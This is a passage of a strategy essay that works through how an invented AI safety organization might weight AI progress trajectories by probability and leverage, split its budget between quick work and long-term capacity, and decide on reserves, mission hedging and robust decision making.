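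Counting the same evidence twice is harder to notice, because it feels like careful reading. METR published on 5 November. Cotra responded the next day with a post arguing that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project's forecast followed on 10 November and Davidson's analysis on 18 November. All four depend heavily on one report, and Cotra had not seen the unredacted version, but a busy director could easily treat them as separate warnings. If the organization applied its discounted likelihoods three times, as though three independent reports had arrived, it would assign 66% to acceleration, 29% to steady progress and 5% to slowdown.

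The later analyses are still worth reading because a good argument can change the likelihood that the organization gives to METR's report, but they don't justify another multiplication. The same caution applies to the AI Futures Project's simple models, which agree with each other partly because they share data from METR and Anthropic. The organization can catch most of this double counting by adding a column to its evidence log for the source of the underlying data, then making a single update for all entries with the same source.

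## Weighting each trajectory by what the organization can change in it

The invented organization puts the probability of acceleration and steady progress at 42% each and slowdown at 16%. But it may be able to do much more good in one of these futures than in another, in which case the most likely trajectory need not get the most effort.

Leverage is how much good an effort does if a particular trajectory or timeline turns out to be the real one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of work would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points under steady progress and by 0.5 points under acceleration. If steady progress has a 60% chance and acceleration has a 20% chance, the expected cuts are 0.06 and 0.1 points, so acceleration deserves more of the effort even though it probably won't happen.

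The general rule is

weight = probability × leverage

with the results then scaled to add up to 100%. Only the ratios between leverages matter, so an organization can set steady progress at 1 and judge the others against it. The weights are also a reasonable first guess at how to split effort. If each doubling of the effort aimed at a trajectory adds the same amount of good, the best split matches the weights exactly.

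Danger alone doesn't create leverage. If nothing the organization does could change the outcome of some terrible scenario, its leverage there is zero.

### Do fast scenarios have more leverage?

The usual argument for giving fast scenarios extra weight is that fewer people will have worked on the problem. If AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, nearly everyone who helps will already be in the field today, so each person makes more difference. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that the near future is easier to predict. We can guess which companies will build the systems and roughly how, but after a long AI winter, today's research might concern the wrong kind of system. It's also easier to prepare for a fast scenario and switch to a slower one later than the reverse, except for slow work such as building a movement.

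Higher risk is a less straightforward reason to give a scenario more weight. In one common model, a given effort multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount, so it changes the probability of success most when that probability is near 50%. The change is roughly proportional to p × (1 − p), where *p* is the risk of failure. Two people can therefore agree that fast progress is more dangerous but disagree about where effort does more good. Someone who puts the risk at 30% in a fast scenario and 5% in a slow one gets 0.21 and 0.0475, so effort does over four times as much good in the fast one. A pessimist who puts the risks at 95% and 60% gets 0.0475 and 0.24, so effort does about five times as much good in the slow one.

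Slower scenarios also give junior researchers time to become senior, understanding time to improve, and governments time to act. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a major source of people and money for AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold over eight years. That growth helps a funder who saves money for later, but it also means that other people will probably have taken the best opportunities by then.

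Delaney finds the reasons for acting on short timelines somewhat stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast. In Ord's forecast, that percentile falls somewhere between 2031 and 2038. An organization that has probabilities for all its trajectories can weigh the trajectories directly instead of using this shortcut.

### Forethought's three dates

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor's rough research note on leverage, published for Forethought in January 2026, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. It sets aside how likely each date is.

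| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A current leading US company | Probably the US, perhaps China | The US or China, about equally likely |
| The wider world | Much like today, with little AI use outside software | Has lived with AI for a decade | Relies on AI throughout the economy |
| Progress after automation | Very fast, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
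| The safety field | Rich, but unable to spend most of its money in time | Eight more years of growth | Better understanding, but perhaps few good uses for its money |

The note then separates two ways to do good. One is to make it less likely that AI systems seize control from people, known as an AI takeover. The other is to make the future better if people avoid a takeover, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI. Forethought calls the second "trajectory impact", a term unrelated to trajectories of AI progress.

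A newsletter version of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula for the total gain at a given date. With simpler symbols, it is

gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

*P* is the chance of avoiding takeover, and *K* is how good the future will be if people avoid it, from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript 0 means without the extra work, and 1 means with it. As an invented example, suppose *P* is 80% and *K* is 0.25. Raising *P* to 82% gains 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Raising *K* to 0.27 instead gains 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016.

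So work to prevent takeover is worth more at dates when the future after success looks good. It gains much less, for example, if a dictator will then use the same AI to rule the world. Work to improve that future is also worth more at dates when takeover is unlikely. People often overlook both points and consider only when they could most reduce the risk of takeover.

### What success is worth at each date

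To compare the dates, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities, assuming that people avoid an AI takeover. Each probability is also conditional on the earlier steps going well, so the four can be multiplied together.

| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never gain control of nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
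| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Product, as published** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Dividing the 2035 figure by the 2027 figure gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. If a researcher could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would have to cut it by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario to have greater leverage there.

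Both estimates favour the middle date because the early and late dates have different problems. In 2027, very fast progress would make it easier for a small group to seize power, and people might hastily lock in values they would later regret. Taylor puts the risk of an AI-assisted coup in a dominant United States at 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. But by 2045 China is much more likely to lead. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over everyone else at 10% in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thinks extreme concentration of power would be about 50% likely if that happened.

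Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, so 2035 comes out about 1.75 times as good as 2045, rather than the 1.93 in the note. This doesn't change the ranking.

A bigger problem is that nearly all of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the last two chances in the table. If those were the same at both dates, the ratios would fall to 1.04 and 1.06. Those two chances are also the hardest to estimate, and the estimates depend on moral views. Taylor calls the numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about the last one. MacAskill's figures for good values are low partly because he gives some weight to a narrow standard that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would meet. A safety organization that mainly wants to prevent catastrophes and coups could therefore treat success in 2027 and 2035 as about equally valuable.

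Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Taylor and MacAskill had expected later dates to come out best, and say they hadn't fully appreciated how much China's growing influence would matter. They consider the idea of counting the value of success more important than their numbers. That seems right, and organizations shouldn't base a budget on differences this small.

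### Different advice for workers and funders

For work against takeover, Forethought advises people who can start useful work immediately to focus on early dates, and funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. The value of success is the same for both groups, but they differ in how much they can reduce the risk.

An experienced researcher can begin this week, and in a 2027 scenario few others could learn the job in time. Forethought finds it plausible that such people could reduce risk enough in that scenario to outweigh the greater value of success in 2035. A funder with tens of billions of dollars can do less in a 2027 scenario, because new organizations take time to start and new researchers take time to train, so much of the money would arrive too late. With more years, funders can increase spending gradually. If progress after automation is slower, they may also have a long period in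 which they can pay for AI systems that do research, which need no recruiting or training.

For work to improve the future after a takeover is avoided, Forethought tentatively suggests focusing on dates like 2045, because a takeover is probably less likely then. The safety field will have had longer to grow, and slower progress leaves more time to use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones. However, current models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to train to respect human values, which favors earlier dates. Forethought is also unsure whether this work gets easier with time. People will understand the problems better, but the safety field may have less influence if governments or Chinese companies run the leading projects.

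The invented organization resembles the researcher more than the big funder. It has about $5 million a year for grants and computing. Existing research groups could put that money to use within months, so the organization uses the same leverages for its staff and its grants.

### From dates to trajectories

A leverage estimate for 2027 isn't yet an estimate for acceleration, because research could become fully automated early or late under any of the trajectories. The organization has to add the chance of each date given each trajectory, and then take an average:

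leverage of a trajectory = sum of (chance of each date in that trajectory × leverage at that date)

With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Full automation of AI research | Leverage | Acceleration | Steady progress | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 2.0 | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| 2029 to 2035 | 1.0 | 40% | 65% | 25% |
| After 2035 | 0.4 | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| **Average leverage** | | **1.52** | **1.03** | **0.63** |

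The organization rounds these to 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6. It can check the percentages by combining them with its prior. The result is about a 30% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, and if the staff find that absurd, something in the table is wrong.

The leverage of 2.0 also needs checking. If success in an early scenario is worth less than in a middle one, by Taylor's or MacAskill's ratio, the organization can use 2.0 only if it believes its work would reduce takeover risk 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the early scenario. That is plausible for a team that can test next month's models, but hard to believe for one that would spend the next year hiring.

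A date also doesn't show how much warning people would get. Research might become fully automated in 2033 after years of steady improvement, or after a long stall and a sudden burst, and governments would have far less time to react to the burst. An organization that expects a burst should estimate separately how much it could change in that case.

Deliberate restraint is another exception. Forethought expects slower progress after late automation partly because lateness suggests that AI is hard to improve. That doesn't follow if automation is late because developers paused, since chips and ideas could accumulate during the pause. Most of the organization's 16% for slowdown comes from restraint, so the 0.6 for that trajectory is rougher than the other two figures.

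### How the November evidence affects the note

METR's report on Anthropic mainly affects the probability of an early date, which Forethought had left aside. Cotra points out that Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's findings show it already has. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than Lifland and colleagues do. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

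These disagreements about probability affect a scenario's weight more than the value of success does. Raising the probability of the 2027 scenario from 10% to 40% quadruples its weight, while applying MacAskill's ratio reduces it by only about a third.

The effect on leverage is less clear. The end of 2027 was nearly two years away when Forethought published the note, and about one year away by December 2026. Leverage in that scenario has fallen for anyone whose work takes more than a year to have an effect, but it may have risen for a team that can act within weeks.

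Forethought also expected few other institutions to be ready in 2027. That still looks mostly right for the US government. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. But Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower progress, so work on early scenarios may now be less neglected.

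Two of Forethought's reasons for distinguishing the dates have weakened. Forethought assumed that early automation would keep advanced AI mostly in American hands, but Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built soon, and perhaps the model itself. Forethought also assumed that progress would be fastest if automation came early. If the acceleration fades, as Davidson thinks it might, even automation in 2027 could leave more time to respond.

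Mowshowitz also separates the date when AI reaches some ability from the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. An organization's leverage depends on the point of no return. For example, if the companies decide how they will supervise automated researchers six months before they have any, a project that finishes just before the automation will be too late to influence that decision.

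### The organization's weights

The organization can now apply the rule. All its leverages are invented.

| | Acceleration | Steady progress | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Leverage | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.096 |
| **Weight** | **55%** | **37%** | **8%** |

The products add up to 1.146, and 0.63 is 55% of that. Acceleration and steady progress were equally likely, but acceleration now has about 1.5 times the weight of steady progress.

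Other reasonable leverages give quite different weights with the same probabilities:

| View of the organization's work | Leverages | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equally useful everywhere | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 42 / 42 / 16 |
| Often too late if progress accelerates | 0.8 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 37 / 46 / 17 |
| Far more useful if progress accelerates | 3.0 / 1.0 / 0.6 | 71 / 24 / 5 |
| Very useful for making a pause work | 1.5 / 1.0 / 2.0 | 46 / 31 / 23 |

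The probability of acceleration was also uncertain. Ignoring METR's report would make the weights 43/43/14, while taking it at face value would make them 68/28/4. The weight on acceleration varies about as much across the four rows above. Organizations usually argue far more about forecasts than leverage, so they may learn more from an hour spent on leverage.

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast 2027 would allow, or if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027. This is a reason not to ignore the trajectories with smaller weights.

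### Two ways to misuse leverage

People can easily mistake a weight for a probability when they repeat it. For example, the director might tell the board that acceleration has a weight of 55%, a board member might tell a journalist that the organization expects acceleration, and six months later the staff might start their next update from 55% instead of their probability estimate of 42%. If the organization recorded 55% as its prediction, it would look overconfident even if the 42% estimate was perfectly calibrated.

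The staff can usually sort a reason into the probability or leverage column by asking whether it would change their bet on the index scores at the end of 2029. Faster chip deliveries would, so they belong under probability, while a shortage of safety researchers probably wouldn't, so it belongs under leverage. A few facts belong in both columns. Bad news about AI risk, for instance, could make a pause more likely and governments more willing to listen to advice.

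Applying leverage twice is harder to spot, because each step looks sensible. The research team raises its weight on acceleration because time would be short. The finance committee assumes the weights it receives are probabilities and shifts more money to acceleration for the same reason. If both use the organization's leverages, the weights for acceleration, steady progress and slowdown go from 55/37/8 to 66/30/4, and slowdown gets half the weight it should. The committee can prevent this by asking to see each trajectory's probability and leverage as well as its weight.

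## Dividing people and money across trajectories

The invented organization multiplies each trajectory's probability by its leverage, which gives acceleration a weight of 55%, steady progress 37% and slowdown 8%. Most activities are useful in more than one trajectory, so it can't just spend 55% of its budget on acceleration. It first has to judge how useful each activity would be in each trajectory.

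### Sorting activities by lead time

| Activity | Lead time (invented) | Acceleration | Steady progress | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing new models | 1 month | Very useful | Useful | Few new dangers to find |
| Ready-made safeguards | 6 months | Very useful | Useful | Often outdated before anyone needs them |
| Drafting policy | 3 months for a draft, 1 to 2 years for a law | Useful if the draft exists before a crisis | Useful | Useful, if lawmakers stay interested |
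| Training researchers | 3 years | Mostly too late | Very useful | Very useful |
| Founding a research field | 5 to 10 years | Too late | Useful | Very useful |
| Holding reserves | Weeks | Useful if there is still someone to hire | Useful | Keeps programmes alive if donors lose money |

Ready-made safeguards, such as software that monitors AI agents, are tools that a company could switch on within days. They are most useful when progress is fast, because the models that need them arrive soon and resemble the models researchers built them for.

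Policy drafts are harder to classify. A small team can write a bill in three months, and it can then sit unused for years until lawmakers want it. The bill keeps most of its value in every trajectory unless its details depend on one generation of models.

### The payoff table

The organization groups these activities into quick work (tests, safeguards and policy drafts) and long-term capacity (training and new fields). It then gives each group an invented score for what the whole $10 million budget would achieve in each trajectory:

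| | Acceleration | Steady progress | Slowdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 55% | 37% | 8% | |
| Quick work | 10 | 5 | 2 | **7.51** |
| Long-term capacity | 1 | 7 | 9 | **3.86** |

The expected values are

0.55 × 10 + 0.37 × 5 + 0.08 × 2 = 7.51

0.55 × 1 + 0.37 × 7 + 0.08 × 9 = 3.86

The scores measure how much work is ready in time and still relevant when people need it. They leave out how much difference the work then makes, because the weights already include leverage.

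Suppose each dollar achieves as much as the one before. If *x* is the share of the budget that goes to quick work, the total is

7.51 × x + 3.86 × (1 − x) = 3.86 + 3.65 × x

Each additional 10% given to quick work adds 0.365 points, so the best plan gives it everything. Long-term capacity gets nothing, even though the organization thinks there is a good chance it will turn out to be the better choice.

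### Why diminishing returns justify spreading effort

With constant returns, an uncertain organization should still put its whole budget into the kind of work with the higher expected value, because uncertainty only changes the two expected values. If it gave all three trajectories equal weight, the two kinds of work would tie at 5.67 points, so every split would be equally good. Hedging would make the result more predictable without raising the average.

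Spreading effort raises the average when returns diminish. The first model tester checks the most worrying models, and the tenth checks models that matter less. A common way to represent this is to make output grow with the square root of spending, so that doubling the money raises output by 41%. The total is then

7.51 × √x + 3.86 × √(1 − x)

At the best split, moving one more dollar in either direction gains nothing. This happens when the two amounts are in the ratio of the squared expected values:

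x = 7.51² / (7.51² + 3.86²) = 56.4 / 71.3 = 79%

That plan is worth 8.44 points, 12% more than the 7.51 from quick work alone. Even if the organization were certain that progress would be steady, it would still put 5² / (5² + 7²), or 34%, into quick work.

The split depends on how fast returns fall:

| Doubling the money raises output by | Best share for quick work |
|---|---|
| 100% (constant returns) | 100% |
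| 74% | 97% |
| 41% (square root) | 79% |
| 23% | 72% |

The last row uses a guess from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) about what doubling a year's spending on safety research would achieve. The paper's guess for spending on influence is even lower, at 15%. Both guesses are for the whole field, and returns within a single organization could fall faster or slower.

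### Limiting the largest regret

Staff who distrust the weights altogether can choose the plan whose largest regret across the trajectories is smallest, which requires no probabilities. A plan's regret in a trajectory is the gap between what it achieves and what the best plan for that trajectory would have achieved.

With constant returns, quick work alone is best under acceleration, and long-term capacity alone is best in the other two trajectories. The regrets are therefore 9 × (1 − x) under acceleration, 2 × x under steady progress and 7 × x under slowdown. Setting 9 × (1 − x) equal to 7 × x minimizes the largest regret and gives x = 9/16, or about 56%.

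| Plan | Acceleration | Steady progress | Slowdown | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quick work | 0 | 2 | 7 | **7** |
| 56% quick work | 3.9 | 1.1 | 3.9 | **3.9** |
| All long-term capacity | 9 | 0 | 0 | **9** |

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a general formula for a choice between two actions. The formula takes the most that each action could fall short of the other, multiplies these two losses, and divides by their sum. Here the result is 9 × 7 / (9 + 7) = 3.94.

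The economist Charles Manski has argued for this kind of diversification in public policy. His *Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity* (2009) shows that a planner who minimizes the largest regret will often give different treatments to people who look identical. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains the appeal: a planner who splits people between two treatments makes both possible errors but makes each one smaller. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarizes a related result from finance, that an even split nearly maximizes the worst expected outcome when every option is highly and about equally uncertain. In the invented example, an even split yields at least 5.5 points in every trajectory.

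One weakness of the regret rule is that its split depends on which trajectories the planner lists, however unlikely they are. If the planner adds a twenty-year stall in which long-term capacity would score 20 and quick work 1, the share for quick work falls from 56% to 32%, even if nobody gives the stall more than a 1% chance.

The 56% figure also depends on counting a lost point as equally bad in every trajectory. If the organization trusts its leverage estimates of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6, it should multiply the regrets by them. The largest regret then becomes 13.5 under acceleration and 4.2 under slowdown, which puts 76% into quick work. Most of the gap between 56% and 79% therefore comes from leaving out leverage, and a planner who rejects the probabilities may still want to keep the leverage estimates.

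### Choosing a split

Under square-root returns, the total changes very little near the best split, while the largest regret changes a lot:

| Share for quick work | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.51 | 7.2 |
| 79% | 8.44 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 8.40 | 2.6 |
| 57% | 8.20 | 1.8 |

Going from 79% to 70% lowers expected value by about half a percent and cuts the largest regret by a fifth. The organization chooses 70%. Someone who cares more about avoiding a bad result could reasonably choose 57%, which lowers expected value by 3%.

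The budget might look like this, with each of the 20 staff costing $250,000 a year:

| Activity | Staff | Grants and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new models | 6 | $1.5 million |
| Ready-made safeguards | 5 | $2.0 million |
| Drafting policy | 3 | none |
| Training researchers | 6 | $1.5 million |

The first three rows add up to $7 million. People are harder to move than money, because a good model tester may be a poor teacher. If nearly all the staff are testers and engineers, the organization can still keep the 70 to 30 split by assigning 18 of them to quick work, spending $2.5 million of its grant and computing money on it too, and giving the other $2.5 million to training programmes that other groups run.

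### What the rest of the field is doing

The 79% figure assumes diminishing returns within the organization's own projects. Returns also diminish across the whole field, and this may matter more for a small organization.

Suppose the field spends $500 million a year, 95% of it on quick work, and the square-root formula applies to the field as a whole. An extra dollar for long-term capacity would then do about 2.2 times as much good as an extra dollar for quick work. If the organization moved its entire budget to long-term capacity, that work's share of the field's spending would rise from 5% to only 7%, far below the ideal 21%. The organization should therefore make the move, provided it can do the work well, even though quick work scores higher in its own payoff table.

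This is why the field should spread its effort more than any one member should. The field is large enough to exhaust the best opportunities in any one kind of work, while a member can specialize and let others cover the rest. A person should usually specialize even more, because some investments, such as a PhD, are worth very little half finished. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) similarly suggests a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late AI, instead of one strategy for both.

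Specializing only works if members know roughly what the others are doing. In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk already hedge strongly against early transformative AI, and may even be betting on it, though he admits that the full portfolio is hard to see. His suspicion gives the organization a modest reason to prefer 70% over 79%, but it would need figures on the field's spending before going much further.

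### Are long-term projects undervalued?

Ord argues that the field probably undervalues work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding an organization, building a movement or finishing a PhD. These projects rarely look best when judged over three years, but some keep growing. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which even Ord didn't yet understand, and it now has hundreds of practitioners.

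Ord picked those successes with hindsight, and they began when advanced AI seemed further away. His book example is more useful because a planner can redo it with other numbers. A book with a 1 in 5 chance of arriving too late keeps 80% of its expected value, assuming that a late book is worthless and one that arrives in time keeps its full value. Ord once thought there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

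A 50% chance of arriving too late halves the book's expected value, so it would have to be twice as good as a project that takes effect immediately, compared with 1.25 times as good on Ord's forecast. The invented organization is close to the 50% case. Its percentages imply a 30% chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 and a 48% chance that this happens between 2029 and 2035. If the 48% is spread evenly over those seven years, the chance by the end of 2031, when a book started now would begin to have an effect, is about 51%.

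Besides its lateness, the book is at a disadvantage because direct work is probably worth more now, while AI safety is still neglected. If that adds 50% to the value of direct work (an invented figure), the book has to be 1.9 times as good on Ord's forecast and three times as good on the organization's. The calculation also slightly overstates the book's value, because it counts the book in full even if it starts to have an effect only a month before AI transforms the world.

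Long projects can still be worth choosing, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. The proportion would be lower under the organization's forecast, but a project four times as good as the alternatives would still be the best choice.

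### Research on timing

In the 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asks which kinds of work are best done early. Research on a specific problem is better done later, because distant problems are hard to see clearly and people may study the wrong one. Ord thought it quite plausible that such research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

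Other work is worth more when it's done early. A change of course helps more the sooner it happens, and skills learned early can be used for more years. An hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that has to proceed in stages also needs an early start, although, judging from business examples, Ord thought a couple of years was usually enough.

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away, and concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field before turning to specific research. That decade is over and many forecasts are now much shorter, so by his reasoning a safety organization should be doing mostly direct work. The argument for training researchers therefore depends on the chance that progress turns out to be slower.

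Cotton-Barratt tried to estimate how much the neglect of early scenarios should count in favour of direct work on them. He compared AI within 20 years ("soon") with AI in the 50 years after that ("later"):

value of soon work / value of later work = P × N × R

*P* is how likely the soon case is relative to the later one. *N* compares how well people today can target their work at each case. *R* is how many times as much total work the later problem will receive as the sooner one. The formula assumes that each doubling of total work adds the same chance of success, so the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total.

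Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three terms. These multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though AI seemed far more likely to come later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work today attracts more work tomorrow. It keeps *P* but replaces the other two terms with the ratio of past work on the two problems, which had a median estimate of 3. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable.

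Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of soon work. That caution was right, because the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every term and 153 with the highest. The median *P* is also out of date. It implies an 18% chance that AI arrives within 20 years, given that it arrives within 70, and Ord now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about the same level.

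Cook and Corlouer ask how fast funders should spend. In their model, a single funder controls about $4 billion for AI safety. Each year it spends some of this on research or on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together make up "preparedness". As preparedness increases, the chance that AI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Cook and Corlouer use a computer to search for the spending schedule that gives the highest overall chance of AI going well.

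| Median arrival of AGI | Easy to make safe | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% a year | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

These are average spending rates for the years up to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. Actual spending in 2022 was at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the investment returns.

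The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It mostly leaves out research that other people fund, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. Its exact spending rates are therefore unreliable, but the advice to spend faster when AI may arrive soon seems sound. That advice applies to savings, however, and the organization already spends its whole income every year.

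### How much to keep in reserve

Suppose the organization also has $2 million in savings. By waiting a year, it might learn which trajectory it is on and spend the money accordingly. With perfect knowledge, it would choose quick work under acceleration and long-term capacity otherwise, for an expected value of

0.55 × 10 + 0.37 × 7 + 0.08 × 9 = 8.81

That is 17% more than the 7.51 from spending everything on quick work now. But quick work loses value if it starts a year late and progress accelerates. If it keeps less than 76% of its value, waiting is the worse choice. The organization also won't know the trajectory for certain after a year, because index scores separate the trajectories slowly.

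There is a case for keeping a small reserve for a definite purpose, such as paying for urgent tests or keeping a training programme open. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a clear warning six months before AGI, with a tenth of the funder's money available to spend, improved the outcome by 36%. Surprisingly, the prospect of such a warning raised the best rate of spending beforehand, so it wasn't a reason to save more.

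### Mission hedging

An organization with savings also has to decide how to invest them. Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the problem gets worse, so that the organization has more money when it needs it most. Roth Tran (2017) introduced the term in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, using the example of a charity that fights lung cancer and buys tobacco shares. An AI safety organization could similarly hold shares in chipmakers or AI developers, which may rise if AI progress speeds up.

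In Roth Tran's model, a small shift of money from an ordinary asset to the hedge changes expected results by

covariance(value of an extra dollar, extra return) + average value of an extra dollar × average extra return

The covariance is positive if the hedge does well when an extra dollar does more good. For example, if an anti-smoking campaign persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit, the same campaign helps more people when more people smoke. The hedge can then be worthwhile even if its average return is a little lower.

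The organization could put its $2 million into a broad fund or into AI shares. All the returns here are invented:

| | Acceleration | Steady progress | Slowdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad fund | $2.2 million | $2.2 million | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| AI shares | $3.0 million | $2.0 million | $0.6 million | $2.2 million |

The averages use the organization's probabilities of 42%, 42% and 16%. With leverages of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6, the AI shares do 11% more good than the fund, because they are worth most under acceleration, when money is most useful. But if the organization's work would often be too late under acceleration, with leverages of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, the shares do about 4% less good. The hedge's value therefore depends on whether the organization could still spend a windfall usefully during rapid progress. Many AI safety groups probably couldn't, since hiring takes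 months.

AI shares are also a loose match for AI progress. Nvidia's 14% fall in November came during a year of very fast progress.

Many safety organizations already have this exposure through their donors. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion when the company went public, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many employees may give too, although they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The income of a group that depends on such donors will tend to rise and fall with the fortunes of AI companies. If the group also bought AI shares, it would be poorest in a slowdown caused by a market crash, when its training programme would be most valuable. The invented organization would do better to keep its $2 million in something safe.

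Owning AI shares creates serious conflicts of interest. A group that owns them gains from faster AI, so it may hesitate to support a pause or publish a damaging test result. Even if it never hesitates, governments may doubt its advice once they learn what it owns. A group that tests a company's models shouldn't own that company's shares. Other groups could reduce the problem, but not remove it, by hiring an outside manager, publishing their holdings and following a fixed rule for selling.

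AsiaOne reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund AI safety through Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. But if the nonprofit gives to causes they support, those causes still benefit when Anthropic's value rises.

Buying shares from another investor gives a company no money directly, and Roth Tran's basic model assumes that the investment doesn't make the problem worse. That assumption is less plausible for an early investment in a private AI company, because the money pays for the company's research. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that the strategy suits only foundations trying to combat a specific activity.

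### Token hedges and projects that are too small

A token hedge is a small sum that lets an organization say it has prepared for a trajectory. Suppose the director puts $200,000, or 2% of the budget, into long-term capacity. With constant returns, regret under a slowdown falls only from 7 to 6.9.

The square-root formula credits the same hedge with about half the gain of the best split. This overstates the hedge's value because the formula assumes that the first dollars are always the most productive, while real projects often have fixed costs. If a training programme needs $1.2 million a year for teachers and rooms before it can train anybody, and $60,000 for each researcher after that, $200,000 trains nobody. The organization can detect a token hedge by asking what the money would have produced after three years if the trajectory it was meant for turned out to be real.

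Fixed costs can also make too much diversification wasteful. With $3 million, one programme of this kind trains 30 researchers a year, but two programmes with $1.5 million each train only 10 in total. If the organization gave each of its 20 staff a separate project, it could cover every trajectory without finishing anything useful for any of them. It therefore puts all its long-term money into one training programme and leaves new fields to others.

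Cook and Corlouer's results don't support the idea that the whole field is too small to matter, even though preparedness achieves little at the bottom of their S-shaped curve. When they cut the funder's starting money to a tenth, the funder still achieved 29% of the original result. Minimum sizes matter for particular projects, but a small organization can often avoid them by adding to something that already works. For example, if another group has already paid the fixed costs of a training programme, $600,000 would pay for ten more places.

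## Testing the plan and deciding when to change it

The invented organization plans to spend 70% of its budget on quick work, such as testing new models, and 30% on training researchers. That split is based on three trajectories and a handful of invented scores, and the plan could fail for reasons the scores leave out, such as a donor going bankrupt. Robust decision making is a method for finding such failures in advance. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners start with a plan and search for futures in which it does badly, instead of agreeing on a forecast and choosing the best plan for it, as they usually do.

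### Running one plan through many futures

The method has four steps, which planners repeat until they are satisfied:

1. Propose a plan, and decide what result would count as failure.
2. Work out how the plan does in many futures, each a different combination of uncertain facts. Analysts usually have a computer run hundreds or thousands.
3. Find what the failures have in common.
4. Amend the plan to fix that weakness, run it again, and check what the amendment costs when nothing goes wrong.

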